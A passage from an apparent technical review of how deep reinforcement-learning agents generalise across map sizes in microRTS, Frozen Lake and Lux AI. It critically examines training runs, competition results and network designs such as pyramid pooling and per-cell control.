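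Lemos and colleagues emphasise that the generalist's average was almost 20 points higher than the baseline's. This lead comes entirely from the 8 × 8 map, where the baseline lost every game. The baseline had learned to play there at first, but its results declined after about 100 million steps and never recovered. Lemos and colleagues attribute the decline to the baseline's design and training settings, which were chosen for the 16 × 16 map.

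The generalist also trained for a third as many steps, with 300 million across all three maps compared with 900 million for each set of three specialists. This saves computation but makes its weaker results harder to interpret. It spent 100 million steps on each map, a third of what the specialist had. It may have scored lower on the 16 × 16 map because it had too little practice there, rather than because the maps required conflicting strategies. Training a generalist for 900 million steps would help to separate these explanations.

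### One training run per agent

Each agent in these comparisons was trained only once. In the thesis, Lemos attributes this to limited time and equipment and calls the results preliminary. Lemos, Vieira and colleagues (2023) had already reported the same microRTS scores in *Scale-Invariant Reinforcement Learning in Real-Time Strategy Games*, so the conference paper, the thesis and the later article all describe one experiment.

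The number of runs matters most on the 8 × 8 map, where agents tended to score either very high or very low. Games on a small map against a scripted opponent can be very similar, so a policy with a losing opening may lose all 100 test games. Another run of the baseline might have kept the skill it had at 100 million steps.

Smaller differences are uncertain even for these particular networks. With 100 games per agent, the margin of error for a difference in scores is up to about 14 points, so the baseline's 3.5-point lead on the 24 × 24 map may be due to luck in the test games alone.

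The agents also faced only CoacAI in testing, and all of them had trained against it, so the scores do not show how the generalist would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

### A larger map than any in training

Lemos and colleagues also tested the agents on a 32 × 32 map that none of them had trained on. The 24 × 24 specialist scored 65 and the generalist 53. The 12-point difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that training on several sizes prepared the generalist better for a new size. Extensive training on a map of similar size seems to have mattered more.

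The 24 × 24 specialist could cope with a map whose sides were a third longer, but it did poorly on smaller maps. An architecture that accepts every map size evidently does not make a policy good at every size. The generalist averaged (97 + 131 + 53) / 4, or about 70 points, over all four maps, and Lemos and colleagues report that the next best agent was 17 points behind. No specialist can therefore have averaged more than about 53, or 213 points in total. The 24 × 24 specialist scored 65 on the largest map and at least 87 on its own, which leaves at most about 60 points for the 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 maps combined.

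Both agents scored lower on the 32 × 32 map than on their training maps. The generalist fell from an average of 76 to 53, a generalisation gap of 23 points, and the 24 × 24 specialist lost between 22 and 35 points. Part of this loss may be because the 32 × 32 map is harder to play well in general. Checking this would require a comparison with a specialist trained on that map.

The test also doesn't measure how well an agent handles new layouts. According to Lemos and colleagues, the four maps have the same structure and units and differ only in scale. An agent could have learned where the mines and the enemy base are on this one layout and still have done well at 32 × 32. Training on three fixed maps against four scripted opponents did little to prevent this.

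### How many bins the critic needs

The generalist averaged 76 points when its critic used 4 × 4 bins and 73.5 with 2 × 2 bins. It scored lower with all three sets of bins combined and lowest with 8 × 8 bins, and both drops were especially large on the 16 × 16 map.

Lemos and colleagues suggest that fine bins encourage the critic to memorise particular positions. Similarly, averaging over positions in the Impoola network improved scores on new Procgen levels. The 64 bins may also do worse simply because they give the next layer four times as many weights to train without adding information, since an 8 × 8 map reaches the critic as only four positions. Each design had only one run, so neither explanation is well supported. In the run with 8 × 8 bins, the results dropped twice during training and recovered only once, so an unlucky run could account for much of the difference.

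### Map order and the length of each visit

Each PPO update in these experiments used games from a single map. This keeps the software simple, because maps of different sizes do not fit into one array without padding. The generalist played on each map for 100,000 steps before moving to the next, or about 16 consecutive updates of 6,144 steps each.

Lemos and colleagues trained one agent on the maps in a fixed cycle from smallest to largest, and another on the maps in random order. The fixed cycle gave better scores on all three maps. On the 8 × 8 map, the random-order agent lost all 100 games, while the fixed-cycle agent scored 97.

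They propose that the fixed order lets the agent build up its strategies gradually, from small maps to large ones. But training repeated this cycle about 1,000 times, returning to the 8 × 8 map after each visit to the 24 × 24 map, so it was hardly a curriculum from easy to hard. A further experiment came closer to one. The agent trained for 100 million steps each on the 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 24 × 24 maps, in that order, and its performance dropped sharply at each change. In the final test on the 24 × 24 map, which it had played last, it did 3.5 points better than the agent trained with short visits to each map, but it did worse on the other two maps.

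Forgetting explains these results better than gradual progress does. In the fixed cycle, the agent returns to the 8 × 8 map after 200,000 steps on other maps. If the random agent also changed maps every 100,000 steps, it would have had almost the same total training on each map as the fixed-cycle agent, but with irregular gaps. Over 3,000 map visits, it would go a million steps or more without the 8 × 8 map about 17 times on average. In each of those gaps, it would make over 160 updates on larger maps, any of which could weaken the skills it needed on the small one.

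The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell to zero during training. Updates in the last few visits were therefore too small to erase a working strategy, so the random agent must have lost it earlier or never had one. Its training results showed large drops. However, the baseline specialist, which trained only on the 8 × 8 map, also ended with a score of 0 there. Learning on this map can evidently collapse without any change of map, so the random order may not have been the cause.

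Using several maps in each update would make forgetting less likely, because every update would have to suit all of them. But mixing maps could distort the advantages if the critic misjudged some of the maps. Lemos and colleagues rescale the advantages in each batch so that their average is zero. If the critic underestimates all positions on one map by the same amount, this removes the error when the batch contains only that map. In a mixed batch, actions on that map would look better than they were, and actions on the other maps would look worse.

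### Why the maps may pull in different directions

Lemos and colleagues attribute the scores to the different strategies that suit each map. On the 8 × 8 map, the best plan is to produce many workers and attack at once. Games last longer on the larger maps, where a player does better by building barracks and producing fighters. A network that switches between these maps has to learn both plans and choose the right one from what it observes.

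The generalist's limited view could make this choice difficult. On the 8 × 8 map, the area that affects the orders of a worker near its own base includes the opposite edges and the enemy base, so the policy can identify the map. At the start of a game on a 16 × 16 or 24 × 24 map, the far side lies outside that area. If the surroundings of the base look the same on both maps, the policy has to give the same orders, even if one map calls for an earlier attack. The critic receives a summary of the whole map, but it is used only to evaluate actions during training, so the policy can't use that summary to identify the map. A specialist doesn't have this problem because it needs only one opening. This might be why the same network did so much better on the 16 × 16 map when it trained there alone. Adding the map's size to the policy's input would be a simple test of this explanation.

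The discount on later rewards also favours different behaviour on different maps. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a win 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and a win 500 steps away for less than 1%. The prospect of winning can therefore directly influence the opening on a small map, but on a large map, where a win takes longer, the early orders depend almost entirely on the smaller rewards for harvesting, building and attacking.

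Finally, an agent can play more games on some maps than on others even if it trains for the same number of steps on each. If a game took 400 steps on the 8 × 8 map and 1,600 on the 24 × 24 map, the agent would finish four games on the small map for every one on the large map, so most of the wins and losses it learned from would come from the small map. Lemos and colleagues noticed this imbalance in the generalist's average return, which was closer to that of an agent trained on the 8 × 8 map, and warned that the training routine can favour some maps. The imbalance fits the generalist's high score on the 8 × 8 map, but it does not explain why the generalist fell further behind on the 16 × 16 map than on the 24 × 24 map, where it would have finished the fewest games.

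The generalist had a third of the specialist's practice but scored 27 points more on the 8 × 8 map. This also complicates the idea that the maps conflict, because the generalist should have done worse there if learning to build up on large maps interfered with learning to rush. Either some of what it learned on larger maps helped, or the specialist had a bad run.

### A simpler test in Frozen Lake

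Because results on the smallest map were so unstable, Lemos and colleagues studied the effect of map size in a simpler game, Frozen Lake, in which a character crosses a grid without falling into holes. Their maps ranged from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 cells, and all had the same U-shaped path at different scales. The agent learned with Deep Q-Network (DQN), a predecessor of Rainbow that also estimates the value of each action. Its network had one convolutional layer and used spatial pyramid pooling before the fully connected layers.

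After training the agent on the 8 × 8 map, they guided it along the path on every map and recorded the pooling layer's output at each step. On a map n times as wide, they averaged the outputs over every n steps so all the recordings had the same length. They then measured the distance between the recordings for each pair of maps. A small distance means the network represents the two maps in nearly the same way.

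| | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0 | 51.67 | 71.00 | 69.59 | 68.08 | 65.82 |
| 16 × 16 | 51.67 | 0 | 19.32 | 17.91 | 16.41 | 14.15 |
| 24 × 24 | 71.00 | 19.32 | 0 | 1.40 | 2.91 | 5.17 |

The representation of the 8 × 8 map is far from all the others, while those of the four largest maps are within 5.2 of one another. Lemos and colleagues conclude that the network represents large maps more consistently and that small maps provide too little variety to learn from.

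A small distance can also mean that the network has lost information. A network that produced the same output for every map would have distances of zero and be useless. The distances also add up almost exactly. The distance from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 is 51.67 and from 16 × 16 to 24 × 24 is 19.32, for a total of 70.99, while the direct distance from 8 × 8 to 24 × 24 is 71.00. The same holds for the other maps, so all six lie almost on a straight line. One would expect this if a single overall quantity, such as the strength of the features, changed with map size. It is weaker evidence that the network represents the layout itself differently.

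On the 8 × 8 map, the agent learned the shortest path. With the same policy on the 16 × 16 map, it failed and soon went round in a loop. When the agent trained on the 24 × 24 map instead, most of its chosen moves stayed the same at the corresponding places on a 48 × 48 map. But it often failed to reach the goal even on the 24 × 24 map, so it transferred a poor policy, although Lemos and colleagues describe the transfer as highly successful.

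The Frozen Lake results may not apply to the microRTS agent. The Frozen Lake agent uses the pooling layer's output to choose moves, whereas in microRTS only the critic uses that layer. A poor representation of small maps could therefore harm the microRTS agent's training through bad value estimates, but it would not directly affect the agent's orders during a game.

### Training on generated microRTS maps

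A generator could supply many more maps than these three, with different layouts as well as different sizes. Li tested this idea in microRTS for a master's thesis supervised by Ontañón at Drexel University, *Deep reinforcement learning with procedural content generation in RTS games*. Li trained one agent on procedurally generated scenarios, mainly maps, and compared it with an agent trained without them. Li concluded that generated maps significantly improved generalisation and helped the agent adapt to unseen scenarios.

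This result agrees with the arcade experiments and suggests that agents generalise poorly in strategy games too partly because their training maps lack variety. How far the benefit extends probably depends on whether the test maps come from the same generator as the training maps, as in GVGAI and robot navigation.

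## The microRTS competition: separate networks for separate maps

A designer can train a separate network for each map and load the right one when a game starts, rather than training a single network for all maps. RAISocketAI, the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to win the annual microRTS competition, did this for three of the maps in 2023. It rarely lost on most of the maps it had trained on, but its results on other maps were mixed.

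### Eight known maps and four hidden ones

In the microRTS AI competition, every agent plays every other agent on a set of maps, earning 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. The 2023 edition used eight open maps, which entrants knew in advance, and four hidden ones. The open maps ranged from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 cells. Agents had 100 milliseconds to choose their orders at each step and were not guaranteed a graphics card.

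The microRTS AI competition's *General Rules* (2025) explain that hidden maps discourage entrants from hard-coding strategies for particular maps. But the organisers know the hidden maps and want to enter agents too, so only the open maps count towards the ranking. Failing on the hidden maps therefore does not lower an agent's ranking.

The 2025 rules also give each agent one hour to prepare when it first encounters a map. The agent can play simulated games during that hour and save what it learns for later games.

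### Seven networks

Scott Goodfriend built RAISocketAI and describes it in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*. The agent has seven networks but uses only one per game. It chooses a network trained for the particular map over one trained for maps of that size, provided the computer can run it in time.

| Map | Network |
|---|---|
| NoWhereToRun (9 × 8) | Base network, trained further on this map |
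| Any other map up to 16 × 16 | Base network |
| DoubleGame (24 × 24) | Base network, trained further on this map |
| Distant Resources (32 × 32), fast computer | Base network, trained further on this map |
| Distant Resources (32 × 32), slow computer | General network for medium maps, trained further on this map |
| Any other map with a longer side of 17 to 32 cells | General network for medium maps |
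| Any larger map | General network for large maps |

All seven of RAISocketAI's networks use per-cell control. The agent pads smaller maps with walls to fit the network. The critic averages its features down to a fixed size, which serves the same purpose as the pyramid pooling of Lemos and colleagues. On a hidden map, the agent has to use the base network or one of the two general networks.

### From the base network to the specialists

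The base network trained on five of the open maps and one map from outside the competition, none larger than 16 × 16. For 300 million steps it played only against current and earlier copies of itself. By the end, it won 91% of its games against the opponents that Huang and colleagues had used, but only 20% against CoacAI.

Goodfriend therefore added three rounds of training, each 100 million steps long. In the first, half the games were against CoacAI. In the other two, half were against either CoacAI or Mayari, a hand-written program that had won the 2021 competition. The network eventually won 98% of its games, including about 90% of those against each of these two programs. During training, the emphasis moved from rewards for harvesting and building to wins and losses, as it had for the winner of the first Lux AI competition.

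Next, Goodfriend trained three copies of the base network, each for 100 million steps on a single map. Each copy won more than 90% of its games on its own map. The largest improvement was on Distant Resources, where the base network had won less than 10% of its games. The skills it had learned on small maps were thus nearly useless on this larger map at first, but it learned to win there with further training. Goodfriend did not train a network of the same design from scratch on Distant Resources, so it is unclear how much the earlier training helped.

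This fine-tuning took 3.6 days on one graphics card, compared with about 24 days for the base network. At that speed, the hour of preparation allowed by the 2025 rules would be enough for only about 1.2 million of the 100 million steps, so an agent could not fine-tune a specialist network in this way for a hidden map during the competition.

NoWhereToRun is a different case because the base network had already trained on it. Unlike the other small maps, it has a wall of resources separating the two players. It may have needed a specialist network because its strategy conflicts with those for the other maps, or because the base network practised too little on it as one of six training maps. The 16 × 16 results of Lemos and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way.

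### Results on the open maps

RAISocketAI won the 2023 competition with a win rate of 72%, the highest of the 11 entries. Two programs that the organisers had added for comparison had higher win rates, Mayari with 82% and 2L with 76%. RAISocketAI won most of its games against both, but they beat the other opponents more reliably than it did.

Some of RAISocketAI's losses probably had nothing to do with strategy, so a poor result on one map does not necessarily mean that its policy plays that map badly. The organisers played each map's games in several batches. On the 8 × 8 map basesWorkers, the agent used the same network against the same opponents in all five batches but won 98%, 100%, 100%, 5% and 28% of its games. Goodfriend suspects that some computers ran slowly, which would make the agent skip turns by exceeding its limit of 100 milliseconds. Leaving out such batches raises its win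 rate over both starting sides from 74% to 84%.

### Why the large maps went badly

During development, before the competition, the two general networks won only about 40% of their games and never beat CoacAI or Mayari. They had trained on medium and large open maps, so their low scores reflect a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill on unseen maps.

Goodfriend had to use a design that needs less computation for large maps because of the time limit. A per-cell network computes features for every cell, so doubling the map's width and height quadruples the computation. The base network needs 0.7 billion multiplications per step on a 16 × 16 map and 2.8 billion on a 32 × 32 map. It would need about 11 billion on a 64 × 64 map, while the general network for large maps needs 1.4 billion.

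The design that uses less computation does so by shrinking the map more inside the network. This also affects the receptive field, the area of the map that can influence a unit's orders. At full resolution, each 3 × 3 filter widens this area by 2 cells. After the network has shrunk the map to a quarter of its width, the same filter widens it by 8. Shrinking therefore lets more distant events influence a unit's orders with less computation, but it loses detail about exact positions.

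In theory, the general networks have a receptive field large enough to cover the largest open map, so a narrow view alone cannot explain their results. A network must also learn how to use distant information. Goodfriend suggests that a network trained on small maps learns to gather resources and pursue enemies at short distances, and cannot transfer these skills to longer distances.

The amount of training also mattered. The general networks trained for 200 million steps each, a third as many as the base network. When Goodfriend trained the medium-map network for another 100 million steps on Distant Resources alone, its win rate there reached 85%. So the lower-compute design could learn that map much better than it had in general training. But in a later test on the map against four strong or standard programs, this specialist won 61% of its games, while the specialist with the base design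 won 94%.

BloodBath, the 64 × 64 map, is also difficult because its games are long. A later version of the agent took about 3,500 steps per game there, compared with 925 on Distant Resources. The base network used a discount factor of 0.999 for wins, which reduces a win 925 steps away to 40% of its value and a win 3,500 steps away to 3%. Building up an army before attacking also seems to work better on BloodBath, whereas an early rush works well on all the other open maps.

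### Copying a scripted player first

After the competition, Goodfriend tried imitation learning with three new networks, one each for small, medium and large maps. The networks first learned to predict the orders Mayari gave in games against itself, CoacAI and a simpler program, POLightRush. They then trained further with PPO, using only wins and losses as rewards. None specialised in a single map. The table gives win rates in percent against the same four programs.

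| Map | RAISocketAI | Imitation only | Imitation, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| basesWorkers, 8 × 8 | 99 | 75 | 94 |
| FourBasesWorkers, 8 × 8 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| NoWhereToRun, 9 × 8 | 98 | 85 | 92 |
| basesWorkers, 16 × 16 | 97 | 60 | 98 |
| TwoBasesBarracks, 16 × 16 | 97 | 66 | 74 |
| DoubleGame, 24 × 24 | 98 | 58 | 96 |
| Distant Resources, 32 × 32 | 94 | 78 | 99 |
| BloodBath, 64 × 64 | 25 | 56 | 48 |
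| Average | 88 | 71 | 88 |

One network won 96% of its games on DoubleGame and 99% on Distant Resources, where RAISocketAI had needed two specialist networks. Another won 92% on NoWhereToRun and scored highly on most other small maps. The strategies for these maps evidently do not conflict enough to require separate networks. But the new networks were too slow for the competition's hardware on the largest map, and training them took about 72 days on one graphics card, as long as training all of RAISocketAI.

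Imitation alone gave the best result on BloodBath, where the network won 40% of its games against Mayari and 20% against CoacAI. RAISocketAI had beaten neither. After PPO, these rates fell to 5% and 0%. On TwoBasesBarracks, the win rate against POLightRush fell from 100% to 0%. POLightRush was not among the opponents during PPO training on small maps, so the network may have lost the ability to beat it. Each pairing had only 20 games, but a fall from 20 wins to none is too large to be luck.

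All eight maps in this comparison were training maps, so the high scores are no evidence of transfer.

### RAISocketAI on other maps

The organisers publish results on the hidden maps, but Goodfriend's paper covers only the open ones. Two other studies tested RAISocketAI on maps not on its list of training maps.

*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 agents on three 16 × 16 maps. RAISocketAI had trained on map A, and maps D and I place the bases elsewhere. It came first on D and second on I, so its base network could handle shifted bases without further training.

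The network that Huang and colleagues trained on map A alone lost every game on D and I, even against a program that acts mostly at random. This fits the explanation that training on a single map teaches an agent little about other maps. However, the two agents differ in more than their training maps, since RAISocketAI also trained for longer, against copies of itself and from both starting sides.

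RAISocketAI was still less dominant on the new maps. Leenders and colleagues estimated a strength s for every agent on each map, such that agent i beats agent j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

apart from a small correction for the starting side. From these strengths, RAISocketAI's chance of beating Mayari works out at 99% on map A, 86% on D and 65% on I. Against TMA, the program that won the 2024 competition, it is 90%, 56% and 42%. RAISocketAI played only ten games per opponent on each map, so these figures are rough. The opponents' own strengths and weaknesses on each map also affect them.

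### Programs that search for programs

Most competition entries are programs with explicit rules. Moraes and Lelis (2024) generated such programs automatically in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*. Their programming language has ready-made commands, such as one for harvesting, and loops over all of a player's units. A program can therefore run on a map of any size with any number of units.

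The search starts with a random program and creates 1,000 variants by replacing parts of it. It plays the variants against an opponent, keeps the best one and repeats this until no variant is better. With ordinary random replacements, almost a fifth of the variants behaved exactly like the original, which wasted games. To avoid this, Moraes and Lelis first searched on one 24 × 24 map and collected a library of parts that behaved differently from one another. They drew most replacements from this library when searching on six other maps.

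The table shows how often the resulting programs beat three past winners, in percent, with draws counting as half a win.

| Map | Against CoacAI | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoWhereToRun, 9 × 8 | 55 | 58 | 41 |
| itsNotSafe, 15 × 14 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| letMeOut, 16 × 8 | 73 | 88 | 60 |
| Barricades, 24 × 24 | 45 | 65 | 98 |
| Chambers, 32 × 32 | 38 | 48 | 100 |
| BloodBath, 64 × 64 | 68 | 90 | 100 |

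RAISocketAI did best on NoWhereToRun, the only one of these maps for which it had a specialist network. It controls individual units well in combat, and the programming language can't express that kind of control. It won almost no games on Barricades and Chambers, while CoacAI won more than half of its games there. Moraes and Lelis count Chambers as a new map for RAISocketAI, but Goodfriend lists a 32 × 32 map of that name among the training maps for medium sizes. RAISocketAI probably lost on Chambers because its general network was weak rather than because the layout was unfamiliar.

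Hand-written rules did not guarantee success on new maps either. On the map itsNotSafe, the rule-based bots CoacAI and Mayari lost almost every game. The simple plan of training a ranged fighter and attacking wins there but does not work on other maps.

The comparison also favours the new programs, because Moraes and Lelis searched separately on each map and entered the best of six results. These programs are specialists too, so their high scores do not measure zero-shot transfer. In a control experiment that comes closer to measuring it, searches that started from the program found on the 24 × 24 map beat searches from scratch on most maps. On Chambers, a program similar to that starting point was already strong.

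More recent work uses language models to suggest the initial programs. Leenders and colleagues describe one such system, InnateCoder (2025), as competitive with past microRTS winners.

### Rules that take the map into account

TMA is entirely hand-written and does no search during the game. At every step it chooses whether to attack or defend and whether to use workers or fighters. It chooses fighters if it has barracks, has accumulated resources or is far from the enemy. It then uses the map's size, the distances and the number of units to decide how many workers should harvest and which units to produce.

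The policy of Lemos and colleagues may have been unable to tell a medium map from a large one at the start of a game. TMA doesn't have this problem because its rules receive the map size and distances directly. According to Leenders and colleagues, TMA was the best entry in 2024 both on the open maps and on the open and hidden maps combined. CoacAI and Mayari, which took part only for comparison, placed above it in one of the two rankings. The combined ranking is better evidence of generalisation than the open-map ranking, though it still includes the open maps.

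An agent can also combine fixed rules with learned decisions. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such an agent for the full game of StarCraft II. Scripts managed workers, scouting and combat between individual units. One network used counts of resources, buildings and units to decide what to build. Another used a small overview of the map to decide where to send the army.

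The agent trained on a single map and was tested on two others with different sizes, terrain and mines, one of which also had random starting positions. Against the built-in opponent called "Harder", it won 87% of its games on the training map and 77% and 82% on the new ones, an average drop of 7.5 percentage points. The average drop was the same against the next stronger opponent, but the agent's win rate did not drop against a scripted agent it had faced in training. Across the three training runs, win rates against "Harder" on the new maps varied by 6 or 7 points, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

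The design leaves fewer ways to memorise a map. The network that decides what to build receives no map layout, scripts choose where to put a new base, and the game finds a path for the army. The convolutional network for army movements applies the same filters everywhere on the map. But Lee and colleagues did not test an agent without these modules on the same maps, so they could not measure how much each part contributed.

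### Strategy as a command

Leenders and colleagues also separate strategy from unit control, but they use a learned policy to control the units. A "strategist" issues four commands at a time, for the economy, the mix of fighters, the army's position and the use of workers, with 192 possible combinations. A per-cell network, the "executor", carries them out. During training, the strategist learns which combinations win against which opponent behaviour. During a game, it selects a combination based on what it has observed of the opponent.

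Such an arrangement might help on new maps, because the strategist could order a rush on a small map and a slow build-up on a large one. The experiments do not test this, because Leenders and colleagues trained on maps A, D and I and then played every evaluation game on map A. Only some of the opponents were new, six of the twelve in total.

The agent won 97% of its games against ObiBotKenobi, the 2023 runner-up, and 34% against RAISocketAI. It had not played against either in training. An ordinary PPO agent with the same amount of training won 55% and 1%, respectively. Each method had only one training run.

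Leenders and colleagues attribute the improvement to training the executor on many different commands. This resembles Winter's finding in CodeCraft that agents improved when varying costs made them try every type of drone. Switching strategies during the game does not explain the improvement, because a fixed set of commands, chosen in advance for each opponent, did about as well. When the researchers changed one command at a time, the economy and fighter commands altered what the executor did, but an order to attack did not move the army forward.

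The microRTS competition has since concentrated on smaller maps. All ten public maps in the 2025 competition measure 16 × 16 cells. A separate competition for language models, the 2026 MicroRTS LLM Competition, used 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 maps.

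## Lux AI: from small maps to large ones

Lux AI is a series of programming competitions about gathering resources on generated maps. Its first season, held in 2021 on the competition website Kaggle, received more than 22,000 submissions from over 1,100 teams. It used the same rules and game length for four map sizes, whereas in microRTS larger maps also bring longer games. Armies are also much bigger in Lux AI than in microRTS.

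### An army that grows with its city

The map is a square with sides of 12, 16, 24 or 32 cells. It contains wood, coal and uranium, and one half mirrors the other. Each team starts with one worker and one city tile, and both teams see the whole map. Workers collect resources, which serve as fuel, and a worker with a full load of 100 units can turn it into another city tile. City tiles build workers and carts, but a team cannot have more workers and carts combined than city tiles. After 360 turns, the team with more city tiles wins.

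Every 30 turns of daylight give way to 10 turns of night, when a city tile burns

23 − 5n

units of fuel per turn, where n is the number of friendly city tiles next to it. Four separate tiles burn 4 × 23 = 92 units per turn. In a 2 × 2 block each tile has two neighbours, so together they burn 4 × 13 = 52. A city that runs out of fuel disappears with all its tiles, so a team that builds too fast can lose everything in one night.

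One team can reach 1,000 workers and city tiles on a 32 × 32 map, according to *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023). A 12 × 12 map has only 144 cells, so a team there can have at most 144 city tiles and at most 144 workers and carts. An agent that moves from the smallest map to the largest may therefore have to extrapolate to more units as well as a larger grid.

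The economy also changes with map size. Without roads, a worker moves once every two turns by day and once every four at night, so walking from corner to corner takes about 50 turns on the smallest map and 140 on the largest. Uranium gives 40 times as much fuel per unit as wood, but a team needs 200 research points to mine it, and a city tile can add one point every ten turns. Ten city tiles doing only research need about 200 turns to reach that total, more than half the game, while fifty need about 40. A policy trained on a small map may therefore switch fuels at the wrong time on a larger one.

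### One network for every unit

Chen and colleagues used per-cell control, in which one central network chooses actions for a team's workers, carts and city tiles. Sixteen convolutional layers turn the map into 128 features per cell. An output layer then computes 40 action scores for each cell (19 for a worker, 17 for a cart and 4 for a city tile). This layer applies the same 128 × 40 = 5,120 weights at every cell, so larger maps and additional workers don't require new weights.

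Chen and colleagues give two different descriptions of how their critic reduces the whole map to a single number. In the main text, the critic flattens the features into one long vector, while in the appendix it averages each feature over all positions. The table shows how much the difference matters.

| Map | Action scores | Weights in the output layer | Critic's inputs if flattened | Critic's inputs if averaged |
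|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 5,760 | 5,120 | 18,432 | 128 |
| 32 × 32 | 40,960 | 5,120 | 131,072 | 128 |
| 64 × 64 | 163,840 | 5,120 | 524,288 | 128 |

On a 32 × 32 map, a flattened critic from a 12 × 12 map would need a new final layer with random weights, while an averaging critic could keep its existing weights. The appendix is probably right, since it is more detailed and includes a diagram of the averaging step. However, Chen and colleagues do not state what they did with the critic when they changed the map size.

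A fresh critic would be a serious handicap. Chen and colleagues computed advantages over stretches of 32 turns, and in the later stages of training the only reward came at the end of the game. Only the last stretch of a 360-turn game therefore contains the actual result. In the earlier stretches, the advantage of an order is the critic's estimate at the end of the stretch minus its estimate at the time of the order.

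A unit's orders can depend on any part of the map, so the network avoids the limited field of view that may have hurt the microRTS generalist of Lemos and colleagues. Its sixteen layers of 5 × 5 filters draw on an area 65 cells wide, which covers a 32 × 32 map from any position. Additional layers average each feature over the whole map and use the result to strengthen or weaken features everywhere.

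Still, a network trained on small maps receives unfamiliar inputs on larger ones. One input is the team's number of city tiles divided by 100, which cannot exceed 1.44 on the smallest map (12 × 12) but is 5 for a team with 500 tiles on a larger map. In the map-wide averages, one enemy worker counts for 1/144 on the smallest map and 1/1,024 on the largest. Every cell of a 12 × 12 map is within six steps of the edge, so filters trained only on maps of that size have never processed the open middle of a large map.

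### Three sets of rewards

Chen and colleagues trained with PPO in three phases. The first rewarded the agent for new workers, new city tiles, research and fuel. The second gave a single reward at the end of the game, equal to the square root of the difference in city tiles, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. The third gave 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The researchers tested different combinations on 12 × 12 maps against Toad Brigade's agent, which had won the 2021 competition and also used central per-cell control.

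| Phases used in training | Approximate win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 0 |
| 1 only | 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 70 |
| 1 and 2 | 85 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Over 90 |

The second phase teaches the policy that owning more city tiles wins the game, which it would learn much more slowly from the final result alone. However, the rewards in this phase depend on map size. A margin of 25 tiles earns 5 points and a margin of 400 earns 20, but a margin of 400 is impossible on a 12 × 12 map. The third phase's rewards have the same range on every map, and Chen and colleagues used no discount in the last two phases. Both choices should help a critic's estimates transfer to other map sizes. In microRTS, by contrast, the discount nearly erased the value of a distant win on large maps.

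### From 12 × 12 to 32 × 32

Chen and colleagues first ran a policy trained on 12 × 12 maps on 32 × 32 maps without further training. The workers still collected resources and fuelled their cities, and they arranged some city tiles around woods to protect them. The evidence is a game the policy played against itself, which shows that basic skills carried over but not how often the policy would beat another agent.

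Chen and colleagues then trained the policy further on the large maps. After about 1 million games, it won 90% of its games there against Toad Brigade's agent. A network trained from scratch on large maps won 20% after 1.6 million games. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 1.8 million games for the fine-tuning. If that figure is correct, the transferred policy had an eighth more training on large maps than the network trained from scratch, which is unlikely to explain a difference of 70 percentage points. They report no repeated training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

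The comparison also leaves out the computation used for the earlier training on small maps. On 32 × 32 maps, the simulation ran 2.5 times slower and the network updates 5 times slower, so a game on a small map took between a fifth and two fifths as much computation as one on a large map. If the earlier training took 5 million games, roughly the point at which Chen and colleagues first saw dozens of workers coordinate, it would have used as much computation as 1 to 2 million games on large maps. With fine-tuning, the total comes to 2 to 3 million, compared with 1.6 million for the network trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues conclude that starting small saves training time, but they would have to give both networks the same total computation to establish this. The saving is more convincing for someone who already has a good small-map policy.

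Even so, the policy clearly kept something useful, but strong play still required practice on the large map, as it did for the network fine-tuned on Distant Resources in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*. It is unclear whether the fine-tuned Lux policy could still win on 12 × 12 maps, which matters because the competition uses all four map sizes.

Chen and colleagues also took a policy trained on 32 × 32 maps and ran it on larger ones without fine-tuning. In one game on a 64 × 64 map, one side had 1,069 city tiles and 1,059 other units, and the other had 779 and 768. The network could evidently run an economy with more units than it had encountered in training. But the same policy played both sides, so a weakness that a different opponent would exploit could go unnoticed. On a 128 × 128 map, workers could hardly cross the map before the game ended, because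 a worker without roads can make only about 160 moves in 360 turns and the opposite corner is 254 moves away. Cities never filled the map as they did at 32 × 32, because the rules of the game made that impossible for any policy.

Some competitors handled different map sizes by giving the network a fixed-size input. In *Lux AI 34th Place Solution*, Uto (2021) trained a network with a 32 × 32 input to imitate about 1,000 of Toad Brigade's winning games. A 12 × 12 map fills 14% of that input, so most of the computation goes to empty cells. Uto also used flipped copies of the map and copies shifted by up to five cells, which makes the network less dependent on exact positions.

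### Central control against separate decisions

For comparison, Chen and colleagues built a decentralised policy, which makes a separate decision for each worker. It receives that worker's state, a map, and lists of up to 160 workers and 160 city tiles per side. Its rewards cover the worker's survival and building, what happens to the city tiles, and the team's success. Simple rules control the city tiles.

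The central policy won 98 of 100 games against the decentralised one, so its true win rate is very likely above 90%. The decentralised workers learned to collect resources, build and cooperate locally. In one game they gained an early advantage around a wood, but the central policy's units gradually surrounded them and controlled every resource on the map by turn 120.

The two complete systems in this contest also differed in their networks, their rewards and how they controlled city tiles, so the result does not show how much of the advantage comes from central control itself. For example, the decentralised policy's lists are too short for the largest Lux armies. The result does agree with the StarCraft battles of Han and colleagues, where per-cell control also beat separate decisions.

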